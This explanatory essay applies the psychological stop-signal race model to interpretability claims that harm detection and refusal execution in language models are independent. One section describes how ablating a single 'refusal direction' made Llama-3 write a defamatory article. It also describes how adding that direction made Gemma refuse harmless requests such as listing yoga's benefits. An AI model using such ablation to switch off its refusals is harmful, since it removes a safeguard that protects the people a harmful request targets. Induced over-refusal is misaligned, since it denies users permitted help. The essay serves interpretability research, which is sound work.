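# Can the stop-signal race model separate harm detection from refusal execution in language models?

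## The stop-signal task and refusal in language models

Response inhibition is the ability to hold back an action that has become inappropriate. Psychologists study it with the stop-signal task, in which a person prepares a simple response and sometimes has to cancel it, and they explain the results as a race between responding and stopping. In language models, refusal means declining a request, usually because an answer could do harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, have looked for what produces refusal, and many now split it into two parts. Harm detection is the model's internal registration that a request or text is harmful. Refusal execution is the internal computation that makes the model write a refusal. Some researchers call the two independent. The race model also rests on an idea of independence, but whether it can test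 their claim depends on what each field means by its terms.

### One trial of the stop-signal task

In the stop-signal task, a participant sees an arrow on a screen and presses the left key if it points left and the right key if it points right, as fast as she can. On a minority of trials, a tone sounds shortly after the arrow to signal that she should not press. The time between the arrow and the tone, called the stop-signal delay, varies from trial to trial. People can usually stop if the tone closely follows the arrow, but they usually can't if it sounds just before the finger moves. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, give the everyday example of a pedestrian who is about to cross the street but stops when a car comes round the corner.

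*Comparing the carbon footprint of fMRI data processing and analysis approaches* describes how 248 people did the task in a brain scanner. Each person completed 128 trials, 96 with the arrow alone and 32 with a tone. The arrow stayed up for 1,000 milliseconds and the tone lasted 250. The delay before the tone grew by 50 milliseconds after every successful stop, which made the next stop harder, and shrank by the same amount after every failure.

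In that experiment, the tone came on a quarter of the trials, the share that Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019) recommend in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*. If tones come too often, people delay the key press to see whether one will sound, and the task no longer measures their ability to cancel a response they are already preparing. For the same reason, experimenters tell participants not to wait for the tone.

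The delay distinguishes this task from a simpler one called go/no-go. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (Verbruggen and Logan, 2015) describes a go/no-go task in which a person might press a key for an O and do nothing for an X. The X means "don't press" from the moment it appears, whereas the tone in the stop-signal task comes after the person has started to respond. Psychologists can model both tasks as a race, but only the stop-signal task lets them estimate how long stopping takes.

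The race itself is easy to state. The arrow starts the go process, which produces the response. The tone starts the stop process, which covers everything from the arrival of the stop signal to the cancelling of the response. If the stop process finishes first, no key press occurs. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key in spite of the tone. Counting the go process from the arrow and the stop process from the tone, the participant succeeds in stopping when

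go time > stop-signal delay + stop time.

Suppose the tone comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow and the stop process takes 230 milliseconds, so it finishes 430 milliseconds into the trial. The participant presses the key if the go process takes 400 milliseconds, but not if it takes 500. If the tone comes at 300 milliseconds instead, the stop process finishes at 530, and the participant presses the key in both cases. The later tone changes only the go process's head start, not the speed of either process.

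Researchers cannot time a successful stop directly because it produces no key press. Psychologists therefore infer its duration, the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), from go reaction times and the rate of failed stops. That inference is the main reason the task became popular, though it came fairly late. In *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014) date the first stop-signal experiment to 1948, when Margaret Vince published it. Vince's participants could not stop once the delay passed 50 milliseconds, which already suggested two competing processes. Gordon Logan and William Cowan gave the race model its standard mathematical form in 1984.

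### Activations, probes, steering and ablation

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can read every number inside an open model while it runs, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it starts with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. The resulting vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the model's activations. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

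The software that runs a chat model wraps the user's words in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. A few of these markers come after the request and before the answer. They have no content of their own, but their activations can draw on the whole request through attention, so those activations are a good place to look for signs of what kind of answer the model will give.

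To find a concept in a model's activations, researchers usually look for a direction. They collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each set at some layer and token, and subtract one average from the other to get the direction. Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers. If harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so harmfulness would show up entirely in the first number. Real vectors have thousands of numbers and the direction usually involves many of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

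Another way to get a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input. The probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and uses a function σ to convert the total into a probability, σ(w·h + b). The weights *w* form a direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the two methods, using each to derive a vector from 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that do not. If a probe works on new requests, the activations contain the information it detects, but the model may not use that information.

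A probe alone can't provide evidence that a representation causally influences behaviour. That requires an intervention, and two are common. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the toy model, adding (4, 0) to a harmless request's (1, 2) gives (5, 2), the harmful average. Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, h′ = h − (h·r)r, where *r* is the direction scaled to length one. This turns the toy model's (5, 2) into (0, 2). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that if pushing along a direction reliably changes what the model does, that is evidence that the representation causally influences the behaviour.

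### One harmful request, from reading to refusal

The best-known study applying these methods to refusal is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In one example, they asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction.

The software puts the request into the chat template and cuts it into tokens. As the vectors pass through the layers, attention combines information from the separate words, so the activation at the last word can reflect the whole request. Researchers usually read the harm direction there and the refusal direction a few tokens later, at the template markers that follow the request (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *HARC*). There is also a rough order across the layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026)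 compared 18 pairs of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Information that separates harmful from harmless requests was easiest to read from attention, especially in the early layers. The strongest push towards refusal words came from the MLPs in the late layers.

At the last template marker, the model assigns probabilities to the first word of its answer. A compliant answer might open with "Sure" and a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot". When asked for a defamatory article, Llama-3 refused, saying that it could not create content that defames anyone. When Arditi and colleagues ablated a single direction in its activations and repeated the request, it wrote the article.

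To find that direction, they compared average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template marker after the request, producing a large set of candidates. They tested each candidate on further instructions and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the chosen direction reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

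Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because a model can use such a phrase and then comply, or ramble without using one, they also had a second model judge whether each answer was safe. They called the direction a refusal direction because of what it did, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method could hardly distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful instructions were nearly always the ones the models refused, so subtracting the averages picked up both differences.

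Later work has tried to separate harm detection from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, did so by reading activations at different tokens. *SafeDepth* (2026) and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also distinguish registering harm from acting on it. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that recognition and execution reach "structural independence" in a model's deep layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the single-direction account of refusal by reporting distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, some of which, such as refusing for lack of ability, have little to do with harm.

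A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway. Better detection would help in the first case but might not help in the second. If detection and refusal are independent, engineers might be able to measure and fix each with little concern for the other.

### The argument from the race

No one seems to have published a stop-signal experiment on refusal in a language model. An argument from the race model to the independence of harm detection and refusal execution therefore has to draw on two literatures that grew up separately. Set out in full, it has four premises:

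1. Refusal is a kind of stopping.
2. Harm detection and refusal execution are the two runners in a race.
3. The race model describes the behaviour that results.
4. A race model that fits the behaviour shows its runners to be independent.

If all four hold, harm detection and refusal execution are independent.

The first premise draws on how chat models behave when someone disables refusal. Llama-3 wrote the defamatory article once the refusal direction was removed, as though a compliant answer had been available all along and something had been suppressing it. In this analogy, the go process is whatever produces the compliant answer, the harmful content of the request corresponds to the tone, and refusing corresponds to withholding the key press.

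The second premise rests on studies that find harm and refusal at different tokens, in different layers or along different directions. Because researchers can locate and manipulate harm and refusal separately, the two may well seem like separate runners in the race model, each with its own start and finish.

The third premise has long-standing support in psychology, where the race model explains why people fail to stop more often when the stop signal comes later. The counterpart in a language model would be more frequent compliance when harmful content appears later in a text. The fourth premise relies on Logan and Cowan's assumption that the finishing times of the two processes are independent. Because their model includes this assumption, it is natural to treat a good fit to the data as some evidence for it.

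The conclusion needs every one of these premises, and each will get its own examination.

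## How stopping time is estimated

The third and fourth premises concern whether the race model describes the behaviour and what a good fit would show. Judging either premise requires knowing how psychologists use the timing of key presses to estimate stopping time, which they can't measure directly.

In 1973 Ollman proposed an early version of the race idea, in which people set themselves a private deadline for responding and stop if they detect the signal before it. Ollman also assumed one particular statistical distribution for go times and another for stop times, and the data did not support that version. Logan and Cowan removed the need for such assumptions in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (1984). In their theory a control signal, which might be a tone or a person's own error, starts a stopping process that races against whatever the person is doing or thinking. The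 theory constrains how often people fail to stop and how fast they respond when they fail, whatever the shape of the two distributions. Matzke and colleagues point out that, because the model is so general, it can describe a difference in stopping between two people but can't explain how either of them stops.

### The race as an equation

In the simplest version of the model, the stop process takes the same time on every trial. Write *d* for the stop-signal delay and *s* for the stop time. Since a key press escapes whenever the go time is shorter than the two together, the probability of a failed stop is the share of go times that fall below *d* + *s*:

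P(respond at delay *d*) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = *d* + *s*.

Here f(t) is the density of the go times, a curve whose height shows how common each go time is. The integral is the area under that curve to the left of *d* + *s*. A longer delay moves this cut-off to the right, which increases the area.

Plotting this probability against the delay gives the inhibition function. It rises steadily from 0, at delays so short that the participant always stops, to 1, at delays so long that she never does. The function's position depends on the go process as much as on the stop process, so a high rate of failed stops can result from fast key presses rather than poor stopping.

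### Reading the stop time off the go times

The integration method runs the equation backwards. A psychologist knows the delay, because she set it. She can count how often the participant responded at that delay, and she has the go times from trials without a tone. The stop time *s* is the only unknown, so she looks for the value that makes the area under the curve equal the observed rate of failed stops. In practice this takes four steps:

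1. Rank all the go times from fastest to slowest.
2. Multiply the number of go times by the proportion of stop trials that ended in a response.
3. Find the go time at that rank. This is the estimated moment at which the stop process finished, counted from the arrow.
4. Subtract the delay.

In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, a participant completes 200 go trials and responds on 45% of stop trials. Since 200 × 0.45 is 90, the psychologist estimates the stopping time by subtracting the stop-signal delay from the 90th fastest go time.

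For example, a hypothetical participant has go times spread evenly between 400 and 600 milliseconds. When the stop signal comes 250 milliseconds after the go signal, she still presses the key on 40% of stop trials. The fastest 40% of her go times fall between 400 and 480 milliseconds, so the stop process must finish about 480 milliseconds after the go signal. It started at 250 milliseconds, so her SSRT is 230 milliseconds.

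The psychologist has used the 40% response rate to estimate the stopping time of 230 milliseconds, but the model makes other predictions that she can check. If she moves the tone to 300 milliseconds, the stop process should finish at 530. Because 65% of the go times are shorter than 530 milliseconds, the participant should respond on 65% of the trials with the tone at 300.

The model also predicts how fast the failed stops will be. At the 250-millisecond delay, a key press escapes only if its go time is between 400 and 480 milliseconds, so the failed stops should average 440 milliseconds, compared with 500 for all her go trials. They are faster because the slower presses were stopped, not because the tone sped her up. At the 300-millisecond delay, more of the slower presses escape, so the average for failed stops should rise to 465 milliseconds.

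The same participant shows what moves the inhibition function. With a stop time of 230 milliseconds it is a straight line, from 0 at a delay of 170 milliseconds to 1 at a delay of 370. Three changes to her invented figures have different effects:

- If her stop time lengthens to 260 milliseconds, the function shifts to the left. At the 250-millisecond delay she responds on 55% of stop trials instead of 40%.
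- If all her go times slow by 50 milliseconds, the function shifts to the right, and at the same delay she responds on only 15%.
- If her go times spread out to between 300 and 700 milliseconds, the function flattens. Moving the tone from 250 to 300 milliseconds now adds 12.5 percentage points to her response rate, where it used to add 25.

The slower version of the participant looks far better at stopping, with 15% failures against 40%, though her stop process takes the same time. Researchers can show this by plotting the response rate against the mean go time minus the delay. Both versions respond on 40% of trials when the tone comes 250 milliseconds before their mean go time, so the two curves coincide. If two groups' curves coincide after this adjustment, the groups differ only in how fast they respond. If the curves coincide only after a further adjustment for SSRT, the groups also differ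 in stopping. Matzke and colleagues warn that researchers make this comparison by eye, and that it is often unclear why curves do not line up.

### When the stop time varies

A stop process that always takes 230 milliseconds is a convenience, and nobody believes in it. Logan and Cowan's full model lets the stop time vary from trial to trial, as the go time does:

P(respond at delay *d*) = ∫ f(t) × [1 − F(t − *d*)] dt, over all go times t.

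F(t − *d*) is the probability that the stop process, having started at *d*, has finished by time t. For each possible go time, the equation takes how common that go time is, multiplies it by the chance that the stop process is still running, and adds up the results. Multiplying the two in this way is legitimate only if the go time on a trial has no bearing on the stop time. (The full model also allows for a last stretch of the go process that nothing can halt, but experiments suggest that this stretch is very short.)

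The integration method treats the stop time as fixed. If the stop time varies, the estimated SSRT gets shorter as the delay gets longer. Suppose the invented participant's stop process takes 200 milliseconds on half of the trials and 260 on the other half, so that it averages 230. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, it finishes at 450 or 510. She responds on 25% of the first kind of trial and 55% of the second, which makes 40% overall, and the method correctly gives 230. With a delay of 360 milliseconds, the slower stop process finishes at 620, after even her slowest key press. It would also have lost every time if it had taken 240 milliseconds, so the last 20 don't affect her responses. She responds on 90% of trials, the 90th percentile of her go times is 580, and the estimate drops to 220. With a delay of 160 milliseconds, the quicker stop process finishes well before her fastest key press,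 so some of its speed doesn't affect her responses, and the estimate rises to 250.

An SSRT that falls as the delay increases does not by itself count against the model. Psychologists who use a fixed set of delays usually average the estimates across them. This takes a lot of data. Matzke and colleagues cite advice to collect at least 900 go trials, plus 60 stop trials on five different delays.

### The mean method and the staircase

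Logan and Cowan found a shorter route. If the inhibition function is treated as a distribution of delays, its mean equals the mean go time minus the mean stop time. Rearranged, this gives the mean method:

mean SSRT = mean go time − mean of the inhibition function.

This method does not require the stop time to be constant. If the inhibition function is symmetrical, its mean is the delay at which the participant responds half of the time, and two well-placed delays are enough to find it. The invented participant responds on 40% of trials at a delay of 250 milliseconds and 65% at 300. A straight line between those points reaches 50% at 270 milliseconds, and subtracting 270 from 500 again gives a stop time of 230 milliseconds.

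Most experimenters find that delay with a staircase, the same kind of trial-by-trial adjustment as in the brain-scanner experiment. The delay tends to rise while it is below 270 milliseconds, because the participant stops more often than she fails to, and it tends to fall when it is above 270. Over a session it stays near the value at which the two processes are equally likely to finish first, so its average can be used as the mean of the inhibition function. The integration method also works with a staircase. The psychologist uses the overall response rate to choose the go time and subtracts the average delay.

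The staircase also compensates when a participant deliberately slows down. If she slows all her key presses by 50 milliseconds, the delay rises by about 50 too, and the difference between them stays at 230. Verbruggen and colleagues suggest explaining this to adult participants, so they know that waiting for the tone gains them nothing. Gradual slowing over the session causes more trouble, because the estimate pools early and late key presses. The mean method then overestimates SSRT and the integration method underestimates it. Estimating SSRT separately for each block of trials and averaging the results removes the second bias. *Effects of aging and valence on emotional response inhibition* (2025), a study of how people stop when they see pleasant or unpleasant images, used the integration method in this way.

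The mean method became the most popular because it is simple, but a few very slow key presses can easily distort its estimate. Suppose the invented participant's attention wanders, and the slowest tenth of her go times, which used to average 590 milliseconds, now average 1,090. Her mean go time rises from 500 to 550 milliseconds. Half of her go times are still below 500, so the staircase delay still settles near 270. The mean method now gives an SSRT of 280 milliseconds, although her stopping has not changed. The integration method still gives 230, because slowing the slowest presses further does not affect the ones in the middle.

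Real go times nearly always have such a tail. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) reports an experiment with 192 go trials and 64 stop trials per person. Its averages are close to the invented ones. Participants responded on 49% of stop trials. Their go times averaged 553.6 milliseconds, the delay 306.3 and the SSRT 230.9. Subtracting the average delay from the average go time would have given an SSRT of 247.3 milliseconds, about 16 milliseconds higher than the one reported, and a slow tail would produce an error in that direction. Responses on failed stop trials averaged 465.9 milliseconds, well below the average for go trials, as the model predicts.

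### What the 2019 consensus guide recommends

By 2019, laboratories were running the task and calculating SSRT in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. More than 40 researchers, including Logan, agreed on the 12 recommendations in the consensus guide. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend the integration method, with a correction for missing go responses, for estimating SSRT without assuming a particular shape for the distributions.

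People sometimes fail to press the key even when there is no tone. The same lapses happen on stop trials, where they look like successful stops. The guide therefore recommends keeping the missing responses in the ranking and giving each the longest reaction time the task allows.

An example with the guide's figures of 200 go trials and a 45% response rate, plus some invented details, shows why missing go responses should be ranked last rather than left out. Suppose a participant misses 20 of the 200 go trials, and her other 180 go times are spread evenly between 400 and 600 milliseconds. Her true stop time is 230 milliseconds and the stop-signal delay is 270, so the stop process finishes at 500. She would respond on half of the stop trials, but she lapses on a tenth of them, so she responds on 45%. If the missing go responses are ranked last, the 90th fastest go time is 500 milliseconds,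 and subtracting the delay gives the correct SSRT of 230. If they are left out, 45% of 180 is 81, and the 81st fastest go time is 490 milliseconds. The estimated SSRT is then 220 milliseconds, which is 10 too short.

To compare the methods, Verbruggen and colleagues simulated 100,000 participants whose true stop times they knew. They varied the length of the slow tail, the share of missing go responses (from none to 20%) and the number of trials (from 100 to 800, a quarter of them with a stop signal). They made the go and stop processes independent. The table shows the correlation between true and estimated SSRT across all conditions, and the average error in some of the harder ones, with only 25 stop trials and at least 10% of go responses missing. A minus sign means the estimate was too short.

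| Method | Correlation with true SSRT | Average error, participants kept | Average error, participants excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration, missing responses replaced | 0.57 | −6.4 ms | −35.8 ms |
| Mean method | 0.53 | −16.0 ms | −46.3 ms |
| Integration, missing responses left out | 0.51 | −19.4 ms | −48.5 ms |
| Integration, response rate adjusted for missing responses | 0.43 | +12.5 ms | −17.4 ms |

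The recommended method ranks first, but a correlation of 0.57 is not impressive. The simulation was a hard test because it included many participants with few trials and frequent lapses, and their true stop times differed little. But the race model was exactly true for these simulated participants, so real ones are unlikely to be easier to measure.

The excluded participants in the table were those whose failed stops were slower on average than their go trials. The model predicts the opposite, and the guide's rule is not to estimate SSRT when this happens. Researchers should check this for each participant and condition, counting every response, including presses of the wrong key. In the simulation, the pattern could only arise by chance in small samples, because nothing violated the model. The rule was still useful because these participants had larger estimation errors under all four methods,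 and much larger errors under three.

The guide also advises against estimating SSRT for anyone who responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials, because the staircase has then failed to bring the response rate close to 50%. A high rate of missing go responses is another reason not to estimate SSRT. The guide sets no universal limit for that rate, but recommends that researchers choose one before collecting data.

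The guide's rule of thumb is at least 50 trials with a stop signal. At the recommended 25%, that means 200 trials in all, which take seven to ten minutes. This is enough to compare groups under good conditions, but it may not be enough to draw reliable conclusions about one person, such as a diagnosis based on SSRT. Estimates from 25 stop trials were rarely reliable.

Group comparisons also need a fair number of people. A second set of simulations examined how many are needed to detect a true difference of 15 milliseconds in stop times between two groups. About 58 people per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting it if they could measure stop times perfectly, but they need more because they have to estimate those times. The difference is even harder to detect if one group also has slower and more variable go times, because even the recommended method then underestimates that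 group's SSRT, which hides part of the difference.

### What the estimate stands for

SSRT is usually a single number for each person, so two people can have the same average stop time even if one is consistent and the other is sometimes quick and sometimes very slow. Some newer methods estimate the whole distribution of stop times by assuming its shape, typically a bell curve with a long right-hand tail. They need about 250 stop trials for one person, or fewer if researchers analyse a group together. Matzke and colleagues describe a study of children in which practice shortened the typical stop time but lengthened the slow tail, and a simple average would have blurred these two changes.

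Other methods try to recover the distribution without assuming its shape, but they require an unrealistic amount of data. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) lists three things an experimenter can observe, none of which is the stop time: how often people respond at each delay, the go times on trials without a tone, and the reaction times of failed stops. The idea that people respond when the go process finishes first does not specify how the go and stop processes are related. The paper treats their independence as a separate assumption that the standard model adds.

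Every calculation above assumes that going and stopping are independent. The psychologist who found 230 milliseconds took the participant's go times from trials without a tone and assumed that the go process ran the same way on trials with one. She also assumed that how long the go process took on a given trial was unrelated to how long stopping took. SSRT is one inferred duration for the whole stop process, so her estimate doesn't show how much of the 230 milliseconds the participant spent hearing the tone, recognising it or cancelling the movement.

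## The two independence assumptions and how they fail

The estimate of 230 milliseconds depends on two assumptions. Context independence means that the tone does not affect the go process, and stochastic independence means that go and stop times on the same trial are unrelated. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, and the usual test for them misses many violations.

### The definitions, and a case that breaks each

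Write T_go for the time the go process takes on a trial and T_stop for the time the stop process takes. Context independence means that T_go has the same distribution whether or not there is a stop signal:

P(T_go ≤ t | stop signal) = P(T_go ≤ t | no stop signal), for every time t.

On trials with a tone, T_go is defined whether the go process wins or loses the race. If it loses, T_go is the time it would have taken if nothing had cancelled it. Nobody can observe that time, so the psychologist uses the go times from trials without a tone instead.

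Stochastic independence is about pairs of times on the same trial:

P(T_go ≤ s and T_stop ≤ t) = P(T_go ≤ s) × P(T_stop ≤ t), for all times s and t.

If stochastic independence holds, an unusually slow go process on one trial doesn't indicate whether the stop process is slow too. Both definitions of independence concern how going relates to stopping, and neither covers the steps within the stop process, such as hearing the tone and cancelling the movement.

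Either assumption can fail for the invented participant from the previous section. Suppose she is alert on half of the trials and drowsy on the other half. When she is alert, her go times fall between 400 and 500 milliseconds and stopping takes 200. When she is drowsy, her go times fall between 500 and 600 and stopping takes 260. The tone has no effect on her go times, so context independence holds. Stochastic independence fails because her go and stop processes are both slower when she is drowsy. With the tone at 250 milliseconds, she responds on half of the alert trials and a tenth of the drowsy ones, or 30% overall. From that rate, the integration method estimates an SSRT of 210 milliseconds, although her stop process averages 230.

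For the opposite case, suppose that stopping always takes her 230 milliseconds, but the tone distracts her and slows every go process by 30 milliseconds. Because her stop time never varies, it doesn't depend on her go time, and stochastic independence holds. But context independence fails, because her go times range from 400 to 600 milliseconds without the tone and from 430 to 630 with it. With the tone at 250 milliseconds, she responds on 25% of trials, and the psychologist estimates an SSRT of 200 milliseconds. This is 30 milliseconds too short because the psychologist has mistaken her slower responding for faster stopping.

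### The failed-stop check

Researchers usually test both assumptions at once by checking whether responses on failed stop trials are faster on average than go responses, as described in the consensus guide. Verbruggen and Logan report that most stop-signal studies pass this test.

Both versions of the invented participant pass it too. Her go responses average 500 milliseconds, and her failed stops average about 438 in the alert-and-drowsy case and 455 in the distracted case. The two SSRTs are still too short, by 20 and 30 milliseconds respectively.

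The check is lenient because it tests only whether failed stops are faster than responses on trials without a tone, while the race model also predicts how much faster. If the tone comes at 200 milliseconds and stopping takes 230, the only responses that escape are those between 400 and 430 milliseconds, which average 415. If failed stops averaged 490 instead, they would be 75 milliseconds slower than the model predicts, but the participant would still pass. The check can also detect only tones that slow people down. A tone that made people rush would violate context independence just as much, but it would make their failed stops faster and the check easier to pass.

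When someone does fail, the experimenter can't tell which assumption to blame. Suppose drowsiness has a much larger effect on the invented participant's stopping, so that it takes 150 milliseconds when she is alert and 350 when she is drowsy. With the tone at 200 milliseconds, she always stops on alert trials, and the responses that escape are all drowsy ones between 500 and 550 milliseconds. Her failed stops average 525, slower than her go responses, though the tone has done nothing to her go process. (With these figures the integration method happens to give the correct average stop time of 250 milliseconds, so a failed check doesn't guarantee a wrong estimate either.)

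Colonius and colleagues showed the same thing with more realistic distributions. They kept context independence, gave the main components of the go and stop times a correlation of 0.9, and let the stop component vary more than the go component. Failed stops were slower than go responses, most of all at the shortest delays. They concluded that a failed check means one or both assumptions are wrong, and that it is hard to say which without further information.

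### The ABCD study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study is following 11,878 young people in the United States from the age of nine or ten. They repeat the stop-signal task in a brain scanner, and Bissett, Hagen and colleagues (2021) analysed the first round of results from 8,464 of them in *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*. Failed stops averaged 456 milliseconds and go responses 543, so the group as a whole passed the check. For 524 children, or 6.2%, failed stops were slower than go responses on average. Each child had only about 60 trials with a stop signal, so chance probably accounts for some of these reversals.

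The task's design gave better evidence of a problem. The stop signal was an upright arrow that replaced the left or right arrow instead of appearing alongside it. On go trials the children could see the original arrow for 569 milliseconds on average, but on stop trials they saw it for only 228. When the delay before the stop signal was zero, they never saw the original arrow and had to guess its direction. People respond more slowly to stimuli they see more briefly, so the go process was unlikely to be the same on both kinds of trial.

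The children's errors support this. They pressed the correct key on 90% of the go trials where they responded but on only 79% of failed stops, where their accuracy was lower at shorter delays. In other datasets, accuracy is similar on the two kinds of trial. Context independence therefore seems to have failed for the sample in general, though about 94% of the children passed the usual check.

Bissett and Hagen's group then simulated three ways the brief arrow might have changed responding: by slowing the go process, by leading to guessing, or by confusing the children and slowing both going and stopping. Estimating SSRT as if context independence held produced average errors of 75, 61 and 22 milliseconds respectively, with the guessing error in the opposite direction from the other two. For comparison, the consensus guide's simulations of group differences looked at detecting a gap of 15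 milliseconds.

Bissett and colleagues concluded that no existing model gives a valid SSRT for these data. Researchers involved in designing the task replied that ABCD is mainly a study of differences between children, so an error in the average matters much less than one that changes the children's ranking. That is reasonable if the error is about the same for every child, but the simulated errors changed with the delay, and a staircase gives different children different delays.

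### Slow failed stops at short delays

A faulty display can't explain violations in tasks that keep the go stimulus the same on every trial. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, looked for such violations in 860,568 trials from 675 people. The 14 datasets covered 25 conditions, which included tones and visual stop signals, key presses and eye movements, and tight and relaxed deadlines.

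They compared each failed stop with the go response on the trial just before it. People speed up and slow down over a session, and the staircase adjusts the stop-signal delay in response, so short delays tend to come during fast spells. Comparing a failed stop from a fast spell with the session average would exaggerate how fast it was relative to go responses.

At delays under 200 milliseconds, failed stops were on average slower than the go responses before them. With all the conditions pooled, the difference was statistically significant at delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds. Only six of the 25 individual conditions had a significant violation at any short delay, partly because people rarely fail to stop when the signal comes early, which leaves few trials to compare. Two experiments with 24 people each used fixed delays to collect more of these trials. One produced a significant violation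 only at a delay of 0 milliseconds, and the other, whose shortest delay was 100 milliseconds, produced none.

This is the reverse of what the race model predicts, since failed stops should be fastest at the shortest delays. A slower go process is not enough to explain it. If the tone comes at 100 milliseconds and stopping takes 230, the stop process finishes at 330, so a go process slowed by the tone would lose. Stopping must also have been slow or weak on the trials with slow failed stops. Missed signals can't explain the result either, because the go process would then run alone and failed stops would take as long as go responses, not longer.

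Bissett and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation. The first is that short delays may be special, perhaps because the two signals blur together or because a lapse of attention slows both processes. The second is that the stop process varies in strength from trial to trial, at every delay. A weak stop process slows the go process without cancelling it, and slows it more when the stop signal comes early because it has longer to act. If the second explanation is right, excluding short delays won't solve the problem, because the same interference occurs at long delays but is too small for the check to detect. Both kinds of model produced the pattern in simulations, but Bissett's group had picked the parameters by hand.

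The violations could distort SSRT estimates considerably, because 53% of the stop trials counted had delays of 200 milliseconds or less. Excluding delays under 200 milliseconds made SSRT significantly shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions, all except the one with eye movements. Some of this drop would have happened even if both assumptions held, because the integration method gives longer estimates at short delays whenever the stop time varies. The participants' true stop times are unknown, so the comparison can't show how much error the violations caused.

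Dropping short delays can also change a study's conclusion, which is more worrying. When stop signals came on 40% of trials instead of 20%, SSRT was shorter, as though people stop faster when they expect to have to. The effect appeared only in people whose delays averaged less than 300 milliseconds.

### Studies that found no violation

*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues, 2023) tested the same effect in two online experiments, with final samples of 41 and 46 students. Each student did eight blocks of 160 trials, with stop signals on 50% of trials in four blocks and on 20% in the other four. Average delays ranged from 182 to 275 milliseconds across the conditions, so many of the delays were short.

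To check context independence, they compared the average response times of failed stops and go responses, looked at whether failed stops got slower as the delay grew, compared the whole distributions, and repeated Bissett's comparison with the preceding trial. They found no violation. In the first experiment's 20% blocks, for instance, failed stops averaged 389 milliseconds and go responses 427. SSRT was still shorter when stop signals were frequent, by 11 milliseconds in the first experiment and 12 in the second. Bissett's group had traced this effect to short delays, but here it appeared in data with no sign of a violation.

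Doekemeijer and colleagues suggest that the go task explains why their results differed from Bissett's. Their participants pressed the left key for a left arrow and the right key for a right arrow, while most of Bissett's had to remember which of two keys went with each of four shapes. This is plausible, and they cite another study that used a simple go task and found no violations, but their own experiments didn't vary the difficulty of the go task.

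A larger analysis also found evidence against Bissett. In a conference poster, Donzallaz, Godmann and colleagues (2026) analysed 109 conditions from public datasets, more than four times as many as in the 2021 paper, and found no systematic violations of context independence. For ordinary stopping, with one signal that always means "stop", the evidence now suggests that violations are the exception. The evidence for violations is much stronger when people have to work out whether a signal applies to them.

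### When people must decide whether to stop

In selective stopping, some signals mean "stop" and others mean "carry on". Verbruggen and Logan's 2015 experiments, with 192 participants, varied how hard it was to tell them apart. In one version, participants pressed a key to classify a digit as smaller or larger than five. On a quarter of trials, a coloured shape appeared beside the digit. If the shape matched a cue from the start of the trial, such as "RED CIRCLE", they had to cancel their response and press a key for the shape's location instead. Otherwise they had to ignore it. For half of the participants, the relevant signal stayed the same throughout. For the others, it changed every four trials or, in two of the experiments, could change on every trial.

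Failed stops were 43 milliseconds faster than go responses with a fixed rule, but 7 milliseconds slower with a changing rule. The signals that people were supposed to ignore are even more informative, because they didn't require stopping. They slowed correct responses by 93 milliseconds in the fixed-rule group and 130 in the changing-rule group. The fixed-rule group had passed the failed-stop check, so the check did not detect a substantial effect of the signal on responding.

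Verbruggen and Logan explain these results by capacity sharing. Choosing a response to the digit and deciding what the shape means draw on the same limited capacity, so each runs more slowly while both are under way. A harder decision takes longer, so the go process is slowed for longer. When the decision is easy, the slowing is brief, and failed stops remain faster than go responses because the stop process still cancels the slowest go responses. When the decision is hard, the slowing outweighs this effect and failed stops become slower than go responses.

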